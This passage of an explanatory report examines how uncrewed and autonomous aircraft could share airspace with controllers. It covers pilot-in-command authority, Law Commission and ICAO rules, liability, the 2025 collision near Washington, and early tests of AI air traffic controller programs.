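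Lacher states that the white paper is neither the group's consensus nor a NASA recommendation, and that more research and testing must come first. The group included companies such as Reliable Robotics and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing air taxis, as well as people from the FAA and from the controllers' and airline pilots' unions. Taking part did not mean endorsing the ideas.

### Digital Flight

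NASA's Digital Flight proposal, first published in 2022, goes further and would add a new set of operating rules alongside instrument and visual flight. Lacher and colleagues explain that detect-and-avoid equipment now deals with nearby traffic, and uncrewed traffic management compares plans, mostly before departure. For instrument flights, controllers handle conflicts that are minutes away. Digital Flight would give that job to the operators' software as well.

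It has four elements:

- Software, on the aircraft or on the ground, predicts and resolves conflicts.
- Data services keep that software supplied with a current picture of weather, terrain and airspace.
- Aircraft share their positions and the paths they intend to fly.
- Every operator's software follows the same set of rules for cooperating with other traffic.

Sharing intended paths is the main improvement over detect and avoid. In the Dutch simulation, a survey aircraft's next planned turn was about to take it clear of an airliner, so software with both aircraft's planned paths would not have raised an alert.

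The software would decide, and no pilot or controller would stand by to take over if it failed. Lacher and colleagues would hold the operator responsible to the regulator for the result. The regulator would also set how close each operator's aircraft could fly to others based on how well its system performs, so an operator with better equipment could use tighter spacing.

How well software can keep aircraft apart depends on how many of them share their paths. If every aircraft in an area did, software could plausibly do better than a controller who can speak to only one at a time. But the proposal is meant for airspace shared with ordinary traffic, and according to the white paper, most visual flights file no plan. Instrument flights do have a known route, but a controller can change it by voice. Until someone entered the change, the software would be using an outdated plan, and it might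 turn its aircraft towards the place where the controller had just sent the instrument flight.

### The British reply: one authority for each block

In response to that risk, the Law Commission says controlled airspace needs a single controlling authority, so that aircraft do not receive conflicting instructions. The collision at Überlingen, where a controller and a collision avoidance system gave one crew opposite orders, strongly supports this principle.

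The consultation responses show wide support in aviation for keeping one authority responsible for each volume of airspace. The UK CAA would let an air traffic service contract a drone traffic company to manage uncrewed aircraft, "provided there remains one accountable provider" for the safety of that airspace. The British Gliding Association considered most of the consultation beyond its expertise and saw no need to get involved, as long as each volume of controlled airspace keeps only one overriding authority. The controllers' guild, GATCO, opposed such contracts altogether because Britain has more than 60 air traffic providers and each might agree different terms. It wanted standard terms for any that were made.

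Others see drawbacks. Bird & Bird's *Aviation Autonomy Phase 2*, a law firm's commentary on the review, points out that the one-provider principle makes it hard to have separate controllers for crewed and uncrewed aircraft in the same area. Drone Alliance Europe, an industry group, wanted several providers to compete. The FAA, which also replied, suggested that requiring human controllers might hold back automated services, but called for research to make sure such services do not harm safety.

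Advance permission is compatible with a single authority. Under LAANC the controllers' facility sets the grid, and in the white paper's pre-approved areas the controllers could close the airspace again. In both cases software passes on a decision the controllers have already made. Digital Flight is harder to reconcile with a single authority, because in mixed traffic the operators' software and the controller would each direct some of the aircraft in the same block. There could be a single authority if the controller handed over a whole block for a set time, or if one system resolved every conflict, but either would be a large change for the crewed flights already there. The Law Commission recommended a way to certify traffic management companies, but not how they and controllers should coordinate, because the UK CAA is still working out its policy.

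## Who has legal authority and who answers for a mistake

One controller directs the traffic in a block of airspace, but each aircraft also has a pilot in command, who is legally in charge of it. The pilot in command decides whether the aircraft can safely go where the controller allows.

### The pilot in command has the last word on the aircraft

Section 91.3 of US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in part 91 to the extent needed to deal with it. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

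Under Section 91.123, a pilot may not fly contrary to a controller's instruction except in an emergency, and a pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once. A pilot who deviates from a clearance because of an emergency or a resolution advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible.

The international equivalent is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which ICAO's standards rest. Its main provision, as set out in a 2024 Law Commission consultation paper, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", and allows the pilot to depart from them when safety makes this "absolutely necessary". After an emergency departure from the flight plan, the pilot must notify the controllers as soon as circumstances permit. The wording already suits a remote pilot who supervises automation, because the responsible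 pilot need not be flying the aircraft.

A pilot can refuse an instruction by saying "unable" in situations much less serious than an emergency, and the controller then works out an alternative. The FAA's manual for pilots makes the pilot responsible for requesting an amended clearance if the pilot thinks the one issued would endanger the aircraft. Controllers depend on this because they can't see ice on the wing and may not know how well the aircraft climbs.

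### Why the rules assume a person

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. The controller offered a runway at LaGuardia. The captain replied that he was unable to land there and ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived, and investigators concluded that ditching had given those aboard the best chance of survival.

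The captain used all the abilities that the law expects of a pilot in command. He judged that the aircraft could not reach a runway, refused the one he was offered, and later explained his reasons to investigators. The Law Commission's paper contrasts him with a pilot who ditched a light aircraft in the River Derwent in Derbyshire in 2010 after its engine failed. British investigators thought a field just beyond the river would have been safer. The law gave both pilots the same freedom, and it accepts that some pilots will use it less well than others.

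Software has no such freedom unless someone programs it in. Its designers would have to decide years ahead what counts as "absolutely necessary" and foresee when breaking a rule would be safer than following it. The Law Commission asked consultees whether autonomous aircraft should have a pilot's freedom to depart from the rules in an emergency or should follow a detailed set of emergency rules instead. An earlier consultation on self-driving cars suggests this will be hard to settle. Only 52% of respondents thought a self-driving car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid an accident, which is a far simpler choice than where to land an aircraft that has lost engine power.

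Many ordinary rules also presuppose a pilot with eyes, ears and a voice:

- A pilot must give way to an aircraft that is known to have trouble manoeuvring, or that is visibly towing something.
- British rules, which derive from the European ones, expect radio communication to be spoken.
- On the ground, pilots must understand a marshaller's hand signals.
- A military aircraft intercepting a flight rocks its wings and flashes its lights to mean "follow me". The other pilot answers by doing the same and following.

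Minimum heights and cruising levels are much easier to program because they are plain numbers. Fuel checks are also much easier because they need only a sensor and some arithmetic.

### Anyone who can intervene is a remote pilot

The British government and the UK CAA asked the Law Commission to identify legal barriers to uncrewed flight. The Commission says it published its final report on 20 May 2026 and that its recommendations await the government's decision. The government was due to give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year.

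The Law Commission's report keeps the existing distinction between autonomous and remotely piloted flight. Under the British legal definition it quotes, a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. A person who watches an aircraft fly itself and could change its course is therefore a remote pilot, even if that person never touches the controls. The Law Commission acknowledges that this sets a high bar for autonomous operation and a low one for remote piloting.

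The low bar matters because the report would also give remote pilots the duties of pilots in command. Wherever British aviation law applies to uncrewed aircraft, "pilot" and "pilot-in-command" would include the remote pilot. On a commercial flight, the remote pilot would have the responsibilities of the commander, the legal term for the pilot in command of such a flight. An operator therefore couldn't escape a pilot's duties by arguing that nobody was in the cockpit.

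Some consultees wanted a separate legal role, the flight supervisor, for a person who oversees several aircraft and steps in only when something goes wrong. The Law Commission declined to create one. It could not see how to distinguish a supervisor who can override the aircraft from a remote pilot, and it thought the industry too young to define the role. Keeping the remote pilot role also fits the Chicago Convention.

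That is a sensible answer for now, but it is hard on the remote pilot. The legal test is whether the pilot is able to intervene, not whether there is time to do so. In NASA's queueing model, a call to a pilot with twelve air taxis waited 56 seconds on average. Such a pilot can override any of the twelve aircraft but may still respond too late to the one that needs help.

### One pilot answering for several aircraft

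British law forbids one remote pilot from flying several aircraft at once in the lowest-risk category of drone flight. In other categories, no law specifically forbids it or clearly allows it. The Law Commission recommends that if the UK CAA approves multi-aircraft operations, the regulations should make clear that one person can be the pilot of all the aircraft at the same time.

Consultees were warier, and more of them wanted an upper limit on the number of aircraft per pilot than did not, according to the full report as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. Most of those in favour did not want the law to fix a number, though. The Law Commission agreed that it should not, arguing that a fixed limit would be arbitrary and could hold back a young industry.

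The UK CAA decides how many aircraft one remote pilot may manage, so whether the pilot's responsibility is fair depends largely on what it approves. If it approves too many, the pilot is still legally responsible for all of them.

### Switching between the two modes

An operator might want an aircraft to fly autonomously for most of its route and have a remote pilot take over near the airport. British regulations do not address whether a flight may switch like this. The Law Commission found that the industry and its regulators had hardly discussed such switches, and it did not recommend allowing them. If the government does allow them, the Commission recommends rules on when the transfer may happen and on who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

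Suppose an aircraft flying autonomously accepts a clearance to descend to 5,000 feet, and a remote pilot takes over thirty seconds later. If the software got the altitude wrong, the remote pilot inherits its mistake. A workable rule would probably make the remote pilot responsible only after checking the current clearance with the controller, which takes one more radio call. Pilots already do something similar when they change frequency and report their altitude to the new controller.

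### When nobody is able to intervene

The Law Commission thinks that for a truly autonomous flight, the remote pilot's duties should broadly move to the operator, meaning the company or person running the flight. The operator could delegate tasks to ground staff or cabin crew but would stay legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

The details depend on the category of the flight. In the middle category of risk, which covers most commercial drone work, the current regulation tells the operator to allocate the remote pilot's duties to somebody. With no pilot, the Law Commission doubts that there is anybody suitable to give them to. It recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can meet certain conditions by itself:

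- keep to the limits of its authorisation and the operator's procedures
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and stop the flight if continuing would be dangerous
- respect restrictions in particular areas
- stay away from emergency services at work, unless they have given permission

This list does not include following a controller's instructions, although the UK CAA could make that a condition of the authorisation. The omission is reasonable for small drones at low level, but not for a Caravan flying an instrument approach.

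An uncrewed aircraft of that size would fall into the certified category, which regulators treat much like crewed aviation. Britain has no operating rules for autonomous flights in that category. The Law Commission discussed moving the pilot's duties to the operator, to the cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not intervene in the flight but would be responsible for things like checks before departure. It preferred the operator because one party would then be responsible, but thought it was too early to make a formal recommendation.

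The report takes the same view of the rules of the air. It considers them adequate for remotely piloted flights, because the UK CAA can choose which rules apply to each operation. But many of the rules rely on judgement or voice communication, so they do not fit autonomous flight. The report recommends a forum where regulators, companies and other airspace users would work out how to adapt them.

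The Law Commission does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term, or approval of the most advanced AI in aircraft for at least a decade. This is a forecast about regulators, and the software may be capable much sooner. The FAA has already proposed a drone rule, Part 108, that would do without a conventional remote pilot in command and make the operating company and its designated staff responsible.

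### ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO wrote all its rules on operating aircraft for crews on board until its council adopted Part IV of Annex 6 on 18 March 2024. The new part covers remotely piloted aircraft on international flights and applies from 26 November 2026. A country that doesn't follow an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The standards don't cover domestic flights such as Albuquerque to Durango, though ICAO encourages countries to apply them there too.

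The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) adopts the text almost word for word. The operator designates a remote pilot-in-command, who is "charged with the safe conduct of a flight". Remote pilots must speak and understand the language used on the radio and know the law wherever the aircraft flies. Everyone involved must comply with that law and with the law of the country where the ground station is. A remote pilot in Texas flying an aircraft over Mexico would take instructions from a Mexican controller, as a pilot on board would.

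The remote pilot-in-command also keeps the right to break a local rule when an emergency requires it, but must notify the appropriate authority without delay. If the country concerned requires a written report, the pilot normally has ten days to submit it. A copy goes to the operator's own country and, if different, to the country of the company that provides the ground station.

The standards use a timer called the "decision time" for lost links. The definition does not give a number of seconds, because the time has to suit the airspace and conditions. A link counts as interrupted if it goes silent, but also if it is too slow or too unreliable for its data to be trusted. A satellite link with a two-second delay might therefore count as interrupted in busy airspace even though every message arrives.

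The operator is responsible for the link even if another company runs it. The two must have an agreement covering matters such as performance, security and what happens in an outage, and the operator's national regulator must approve it. The operator must then monitor the service and report any failure to meet the agreed standard. The technical procedures for the link are in a separate volume of Annex 10. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *SD-ATELCOM Volume VI* (2025) adopts that volume, applicable from November 2026.

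ICAO does not forbid autonomous operation. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention lets a country give special authorisation for a pilotless aircraft to fly over its territory, and according to the foreword to the new standards, this includes fully automated aircraft. But the standards apply only to aircraft piloted from a ground station. They let the operator delegate decisions to start, divert or end a flight only to the remote pilot-in-command and, in some companies, a dispatcher. An operator of autonomous aircraft would therefore have no common standard to meet and would need to seek authorisation from each country separately.

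The standards don't yet support carrying people on board either. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* explains some of this caution. Its goal is that such aircraft should "in no way increase safety risks to manned aircraft". No new aircraft could literally meet that goal, because each one adds a little to the risk of collision. Under the Law Commission's more workable version, an uncrewed aircraft should pose no greater risk than a crewed one doing the same job.

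### The software refuses an instruction

Suppose an uncrewed Caravan is flying at 6,000 feet and 120 knots when a controller says, "turn left heading two seven zero, descend and maintain four thousand". The onboard database shows a ridge 4,300 feet high, five miles away on the new heading. If the aircraft complied and descended at 800 feet a minute, it would reach the ridge in two and a half minutes, just as it levelled off 300 feet below the top.

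Controllers work with minimum altitudes that keep aircraft above the terrain, so there has probably been a mistake. The controller may have meant the call for another aircraft, the software may have misrecognized the altitude, or the database may be wrong. The software can't tell which from its calculation alone, but there is time to ask the controller, who can help find out.

The best reply accepts the turn and refuses the descent: "Left heading two seven zero, unable four thousand due to terrain, maintaining six thousand." The controller probably ordered the turn to keep the Caravan away from other traffic, and at 6,000 feet the Caravan will clear the ridge by 1,700 feet. Software that rejected the whole instruction could fly on towards another aircraft to avoid a ridge it was not yet near.

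If the controller then agrees to 6,000 feet, nobody has broken a rule. If the controller insists on the descent and the Caravan does not descend, the American rules, read strictly, allow that only in an emergency. The danger of hitting a ridge would surely count as one. But section 91.3 gives the right to make that decision to the pilot in command, and American regulations define the pilot in command as a person.

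| Arrangement | Who decides to refuse | Who is responsible for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board, software only warns | The pilot | The pilot |
| Remote pilot, software only warns | The remote pilot | The remote pilot |
| Software replies itself, remote pilot can override it | The software, unless the remote pilot steps in | The remote pilot |
| Link lost, software hears the controller by radio | The software | The remote pilot in name, with the operator answering for the link and the stored plan |
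| Autonomous operation | The software | The operator, on the Law Commission's view |

The third arrangement is the awkward one, because the remote pilot answers for a decision the software made. That is fair in this case, because two and a half minutes is long enough to read a warning and overrule the software. If the software had refused a turn away from traffic 30 seconds ahead, a remote pilot busy with another aircraft might not have known in time.

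European guidance on the definition of an autonomous operation, which Britain's rules share, excludes flights where a lost link is the only reason the remote pilot can't intervene. The remote pilot therefore remains the pilot in law, although he or she can only telephone the controller.

### Who pays

Responsibility for a flight is separate from liability for damage. In Britain, the same party often has to pay first, however the aircraft is flown. If the Caravan hits the ridge and injures a walker, the aircraft's owner, or a company leasing it long term, must pay even if it did nothing wrong. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on carriage by air, the airline is similarly liable for lost cargo, up to a limit. The Law Commission expects both sets of rules to work for uncrewed aircraft without much change.

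The party that pays can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the software had rightly refused the descent and the remote pilot overrode it, the controller's employer and the remote pilot's employer might share the blame. The United States has no single equivalent of the British rule on ground damage, and a claim over an FAA controller's mistake is made against the federal government.

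Compensation is harder to get after a mid-air collision. Suppose the software wrongly refuses the turn and the Caravan hits a light aircraft. The no-fault rules cover people on the ground and the airline's passengers, so the people in the light aircraft would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective.

- If the remote pilot could have overridden the refusal, their lawyers would argue about whether a careful pilot would have noticed in time.
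- If the flight was autonomous, there is no pilot to blame. They could claim that the operator chose or maintained the system carelessly, or sue the manufacturer for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products.

It is difficult to prove a defect in software that learned from data, because nobody may be able to identify the faulty line of code. Bird & Bird made this point about AI suppliers in 2024, and predicted that operators would want the supplier of a highly automated aircraft to carry the risk. The Law Commission decided that AI and automation called for a more general review of product liability law, and began a separate project on it in 2025. Unless that project leads to a new law, contracts and insurers will largely determine who carries the risk. The Law Commission wants the government's insurance review to cover multi-aircraft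 operations and insurers' access to incident data.

In the responses that the Law Commission published, D-RisQ gave liability as one reason for making safety depend on equipment on board. If safety depended on ground systems, it argued, it would be hard to decide what was at fault after an accident, and therefore who was liable. Relying on equipment on board would reduce the number of possible causes, but in the refusal case the cause could still be the speech recognition, the terrain database, the controller or the pilot who failed to step in.

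The Law Commission recommends compulsory flight data recorders on autonomous drones and air taxis. If an aircraft refused an instruction, the recorder would need to keep what the software received, what it calculated and what it sent to the controller. Otherwise, investigators could see that the aircraft had disobeyed but not why.

Criminal law is less adaptable, because a court can fine a remote pilot or an operator but not software. In Britain, breaking the rules of the air is an offence, and the Chicago Convention obliges countries to prosecute people who do it. The Law Commission recommends reforming the main offence in any case, because it finds it needlessly complicated and its defences unclear.

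Prosecutions are rare, partly because regulators want people to report honest mistakes. The UK CAA calls this "just culture", and in its consultation response it asked for care in preserving it as automation changes people's roles. The concern seems justified, because a remote pilot who may be blamed for the software's refusals has a reason not to report the ones that nearly went wrong, and the software's designers need those reports most.

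## The safety case for waiting and the safety case for acting

Waiting means keeping to the last clearance until a controller answers, or going around if the aircraft is about to land. Acting means changing course first and telling the controller afterwards, whether the remote pilot or the software makes the choice. The law can settle who is responsible for a refused instruction or an unannounced turn, but that doesn't settle whether waiting or acting puts fewer aircraft in danger. Unions of pilots and controllers want people to stay in charge of what aircraft do. Companies working on uncrewed flight think that handling every decision by voice will become a hazard as traffic grows.

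### What a controller knows and an aircraft doesn't

The case for waiting is mainly that the controller has more information. A controller can use flight plans and earlier clearances to foresee conflicts many minutes ahead. Detect-and-avoid equipment has no access to those plans, and Lacher and colleagues put its useful range at tens of seconds to one or two minutes.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is level at 7,000 feet and an airliner is climbing towards it from 4,000. The controller has cleared the airliner only to 6,000 feet, so there is no conflict, but the detect-and-avoid display shows the two aircraft about to meet. A remote pilot who turned without asking would risk meeting a third aircraft, when a call to the controller would have shown that no turn was needed.

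A single authority also prevents contradictory orders like those at Überlingen, and keeps two aircraft from dodging into each other.

The unions add that people can deal with situations nobody programmed. ALPA, the Air Line Pilots Association, told the Senate that it sees cockpit automation as a support for people, not a replacement. It cited an FAA-industry working group's finding that 20% of "normal" flights have a malfunction that requires a person to intervene. ALPA was arguing for two pilots in the cockpit of every airliner, so the figure counts what pilots did, not controllers, and it doesn't show how many of those malfunctions software could have handled. It is a good reason to keep a remote pilot who can step in, but a weak reason to wait for a controller, who usually can't see the malfunction.

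Controllers' representatives have made a narrower argument. In *Written Testimony of Nick Daniels*, Daniels (2025), president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), warned a House subcommittee that drones, air taxis and other newcomers could endanger the system if the FAA did not integrate them properly. He recommended involving the union in designing and testing new technology, which doesn't commit NATCA to having a controller approve every turn.

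### Why developers want the software to decide

The case for acting starts with the limits of radio. SkyGrid, a company developing traffic services for uncrewed aircraft, accepts that voice communication between pilots and controllers works for today's traffic, but its *Airspace Integration of Autonomous Flight* calls this communication "a structural constraint" on more automated and more numerous flights.

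Software can also decide faster and more consistently than a person, according to Lacher and colleagues. It could set a different minimum distance for every pair of aircraft, while a controller can choose only from a handful of standard distances. Two agile aircraft with precise equipment might pass fairly close, but a slow climber with an unreliable link would get more room.

However, software that reacts consistently will also repeat the same mistake on every aircraft that carries it, whereas a tired controller's mistake usually affects one or two flights. An airline could take months to discover a flaw that shows up only in a rare kind of encounter, and would then have to correct it across the fleet.

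Lacher and colleagues list better safety among the hopes for automation but say they did not examine whether those hopes are valid. They also point out that nobody has calculated the collision risk that remains under instrument or visual flight rules, so regulators have no exact figure that the software must improve on.

SkyGrid proposes that an automated service on the ground, rather than each aircraft, keep air taxis apart in their own dedicated airspace. This concedes much of the unions' first point, because something still has to keep track of all the traffic. The remaining dispute is over whether a person on a radio has to do it.

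### How often the conversation goes wrong

Mistakes on the radio are routine and seldom lead to harm. In recordings made on ordinary days at one airport near Pittsburgh, Luvini's team marked twelve violations, or four an hour.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, described an FAA study at two control centres when she presented Congress with the board's analysis of the 2025 collision near Washington (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The study found that communication was the most common threat to safe control, mainly because of congested frequencies, simultaneous transmissions, wrong readbacks and pilots who did not respond. On average, 15% of threats led to an error, and 13% of errors led to a situation with a reduced safety margin. Multiplying the two suggests that about one threat in fifty led to such a situation.

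Controllers can also be slow to notice trouble. In a 2021 study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect an abnormal event. In the head-on example at 300 knots, the aircraft would meet 62 seconds after the warning alert, so a remote pilot who stayed silent and trusted the controller to notice would be taking a serious risk. But Homendy cites research showing that a radio call draws the controller's attention to the calling aircraft, so a pilot who asks isn't relying on the controller to notice the problem unprompted.

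Controllers have a warning system of their own, the conflict alert, which sounds and flashes when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Researchers who analysed 607 of these alerts estimated that 81% to 87% were a nuisance. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert appeared 67% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for the unions' view, because the controllers usually acted before software that had the same radar data. The study also shows the danger of frequent alerts, since people learn to discount them.

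Short staffing strengthens the overload argument. Daniels told Congress in March 2025 that the number of controllers was near a 30-year low and that many worked ten hours a day, six days a week. The FAA met its target of 1,800 new trainees in fiscal year 2024, but after departures it gained only 140 fully certified controllers, up from 15 the year before. Traffic had grown by 6.2% a year since the pandemic, not counting new kinds of aircraft. The industry's trade association, AUVSI (2025), pressed at the same hearing for an air traffic control system that could accommodate those new aircraft. More hiring would ease the shortage, but each controller could still hold only one conversation at a time.

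### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Both aircraft had pilots on board and were talking to the tower, so the accident shows how the ordinary system can perform under severe strain.

One controller was handling both the runways and the helicopters, which normally have a controller of their own at busy times. The jet had been approaching runway 1 from the south when he asked its crew to switch to runway 33. That meant swinging out over the river and turning back towards the airport, across the helicopter's route.

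| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. Interference removes the word "circling", which would have told them that it was about to turn. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight, and the controller makes the crew responsible for avoiding it by eye. |
| 90 seconds | The controller now has 12 aircraft to look after. |
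| About 26 seconds | The conflict alert sounds in the tower. |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 seconds | The jet's TCAS II announces "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Somebody in the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the instruction. The instructor pilot again reports having the aircraft in sight. |
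| 1 second | The jet's crew see the helicopter. |

Much of this supports the developers. The controller and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, about one every four seconds. The most important instruction of the evening was lost because of a switch pressed for less than a second. The conflict alert had been audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half-hour, so it was of little use as a warning by then.

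The NTSB found that the tower had enough people on duty to separate the two jobs and should have done so, so the shortage of controllers was not the direct reason for the controller's workload. The supervisor, who had been in that position for over two hours without a required break, did not see the need to separate them.

The jet also carried TCAS II, which could have told its crew to climb. During a descent, however, TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground, because it would give too many unnecessary ones near runways, and the jet was at about 450 feet. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the newer collision avoidance system for airliners. With its normal height limit, ACAS Xa would have issued no advisory either. When it was allowed to issue advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The simulation covers one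 accident, and the board asks the FAA only to study whether a lower limit is feasible, since false advisories close to a runway are also risky.

Other findings support the unions. The controller gave neither crew the other aircraft's position or a definite instruction. The board concluded that if he had given both, as in a standard safety alert, either crew could have acted in time. Funk (2026), in *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety fixes*, reports that the Army also thinks the controller could have prevented the crash, though it admits failings by the military in its review. The controller knew where both aircraft were going, and neither crew did.

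The controller had also stopped separating the two aircraft. Once he approved visual separation, the helicopter crew were responsible for keeping clear by eye alone. The jet was one of five aircraft coming from the south in the dark. The probable cause, quoted in AIN (2026), includes the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". In that sense the accident is a warning about letting an aircraft act on its own judgement when its sensors are poor.

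The airspace left little room for error. A helicopter flying along the east bank at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the Army had not trained its pilots on the margin of error in their altimeters, and that the helicopter was above its permitted height. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

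The accident therefore doesn't show that either waiting or acting is safer in general. The crews did not get the information the controller had, and the equipment that might have helped the jet's crew to act was silent by design. I expect any arrangement that relies on just one of the two to eventually fail in a similar way.

After the crash, the FAA barred controllers from relying on pilots to maintain visual separation in busy airspace. The rule puts crewed aircraft in much the same position as uncrewed ones, whose remote pilots could never accept responsibility for keeping traffic in sight. It also gives controllers more to do. The NTSB noted that applying the standard distances to every helicopter near the airport would lead to more holding and go-arounds.

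In August 2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) found that aircraft were still getting too close together despite dozens of recommendations. In November, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of capacity at Reagan National Airport (DCA), according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026). The controllers' union, NATCA, supports a Senate bill that would require certain aircraft to use ADS-B equipment (*NiW Today*, 2026).

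### A simple test

The choice between asking and acting depends on what the controller might know and on what the delay costs. Suppose an aircraft is about to do something it has no clearance for:

- *p* is the chance that the controller knows of a conflict that the aircraft can't detect.
- *h* is the harm that asking would avoid if there is such a conflict. If a collision counts as 1, *h* is the chance that the move would end in one.
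- *r* is the risk added by waiting, on the same scale.

Asking first is better when

p × h > r

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the test works. The times come from the earlier example of two aircraft flying head-on at 300 knots.

| Situation | p | h | p × h | r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, one mile out, no clearance | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 | Ask, and go around if no answer comes |
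| The same landing with a fire on board | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 | Land, and announce it |
| Oncoming aircraft, 92 seconds away | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Ask |
| Oncoming aircraft, 62 seconds away | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Turn, then report |
| Oncoming aircraft, 27 seconds away | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 | Follow the resolution advisory |

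For an ordinary landing, asking for clearance would be safer even if hidden conflicts were a hundred times rarer than the table assumes. The controller may have cleared someone else to use the runway, so *h* is high, while a go-around adds little risk. A fire changes the answer because every extra minute in the air is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to Garmin's Autoland. Announcing the landing also lowers *p*, since the tower can clear the runway.

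The case of the oncoming aircraft is less clear-cut. A turn rarely leads to a collision with a third aircraft, because that aircraft would have to be in exactly the wrong place and would probably appear on the remote pilot's display. So *h* is small and stays roughly the same as the two aircraft approach each other, while the risk of waiting climbs steeply. At some point that risk exceeds the benefit of asking for clearance, and the alert times in the detect-and-avoid standard are in effect a fixed estimate of when that happens.

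The estimate can't be right in every sector. At 62 seconds, the table favours turning by a factor of five. In a crowded approach sector, the chance that the controller knows of a hidden conflict might be one in five instead of one in fifty, which would raise *p* × *h* to 1 in 500. Asking would then look better, but a crowded sector usually has a crowded frequency, which also raises the risk of waiting.

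### When the test fails

The test assumes someone answers. If *a* is the chance that a correct answer arrives in time and the pilot understands it, the benefit of asking falls to *p* × *h* × *a*. For the instruction telling the helicopter crew near Washington to pass behind the jet, *a* turned out to be zero.

Waiting for clearance is safe on final approach, because an aircraft that hears nothing can go around and avoid the occupied runway, even if the tower's radio has failed. But waiting for permission to turn away from traffic is dangerous, because the aircraft stays on a collision course until it turns.

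Nobody knows the true probabilities either. The FAA had extensive data on Washington before the accident. One of its systems recorded airplanes and helicopters passing within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other an average of 390 times a month. By another count, there were 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. Automated screening produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. If the FAA could misjudge the risk this badly with so much data, an operator's guess at *p* deserves little trust. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, which would at least show operators where conflicts are common.

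The test also counts only the risk to the aircraft that asks for clearance, although each request delays other aircraft's requests. Suppose a remote pilot calls at the corrective alert, 30 seconds before the warning, and the exchange takes 14 seconds, about the average in NASA's air-taxi recordings. The exchange must start within 16 seconds to finish in time. Under the queueing formula that NASA's researchers used, the average wait reaches 16 seconds when the frequency is busy 53% of the time. The usual correction for calls of similar length raises that figure to about two thirds. Above that level, the average request would still be unfinished when the warning sounded. The remote pilot would then have to turn without clearance, and the call would still have taken up time on the frequency.

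A thunderstorm could push a sector past that limit within minutes, because many aircraft would want to deviate at once. Telling them all to turn without clearance wouldn't solve the problem, because each unannounced turn makes the controller's picture of the traffic less accurate, and clearances become less useful to the aircraft that still request them. Earlier requests and better equipment would help more. The NTSB has recommended conflict alerts that distinguish severe conflicts from minor ones, and radios that warn when one transmission may have blocked another.

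### If the controller is software too

Much of the risk of waiting comes from the time people need to talk. If the controller were a program connected to the aircraft by data link, it could check the aircraft's intended turn against every other clearance in the sector and reply within a second or two. Waiting would then add almost no risk, so the aircraft should ask nearly every time, even with an oncoming aircraft half a minute away. It would still need to act alone if the link failed.

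This works only if the program controls traffic as well as a person does. No such program is in use. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's tools can point out conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. It calls ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, the closest to automating controllers' decisions.

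A team from NATS (Britain's main provider of air traffic control), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute tested two experimental programs on the practical assessment that NATS gives new trainees at the end of a five-month basic course. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that keeps aircraft apart. Each program controlled simulated traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises that were new to it. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a separate assessor gave the final grades.

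| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

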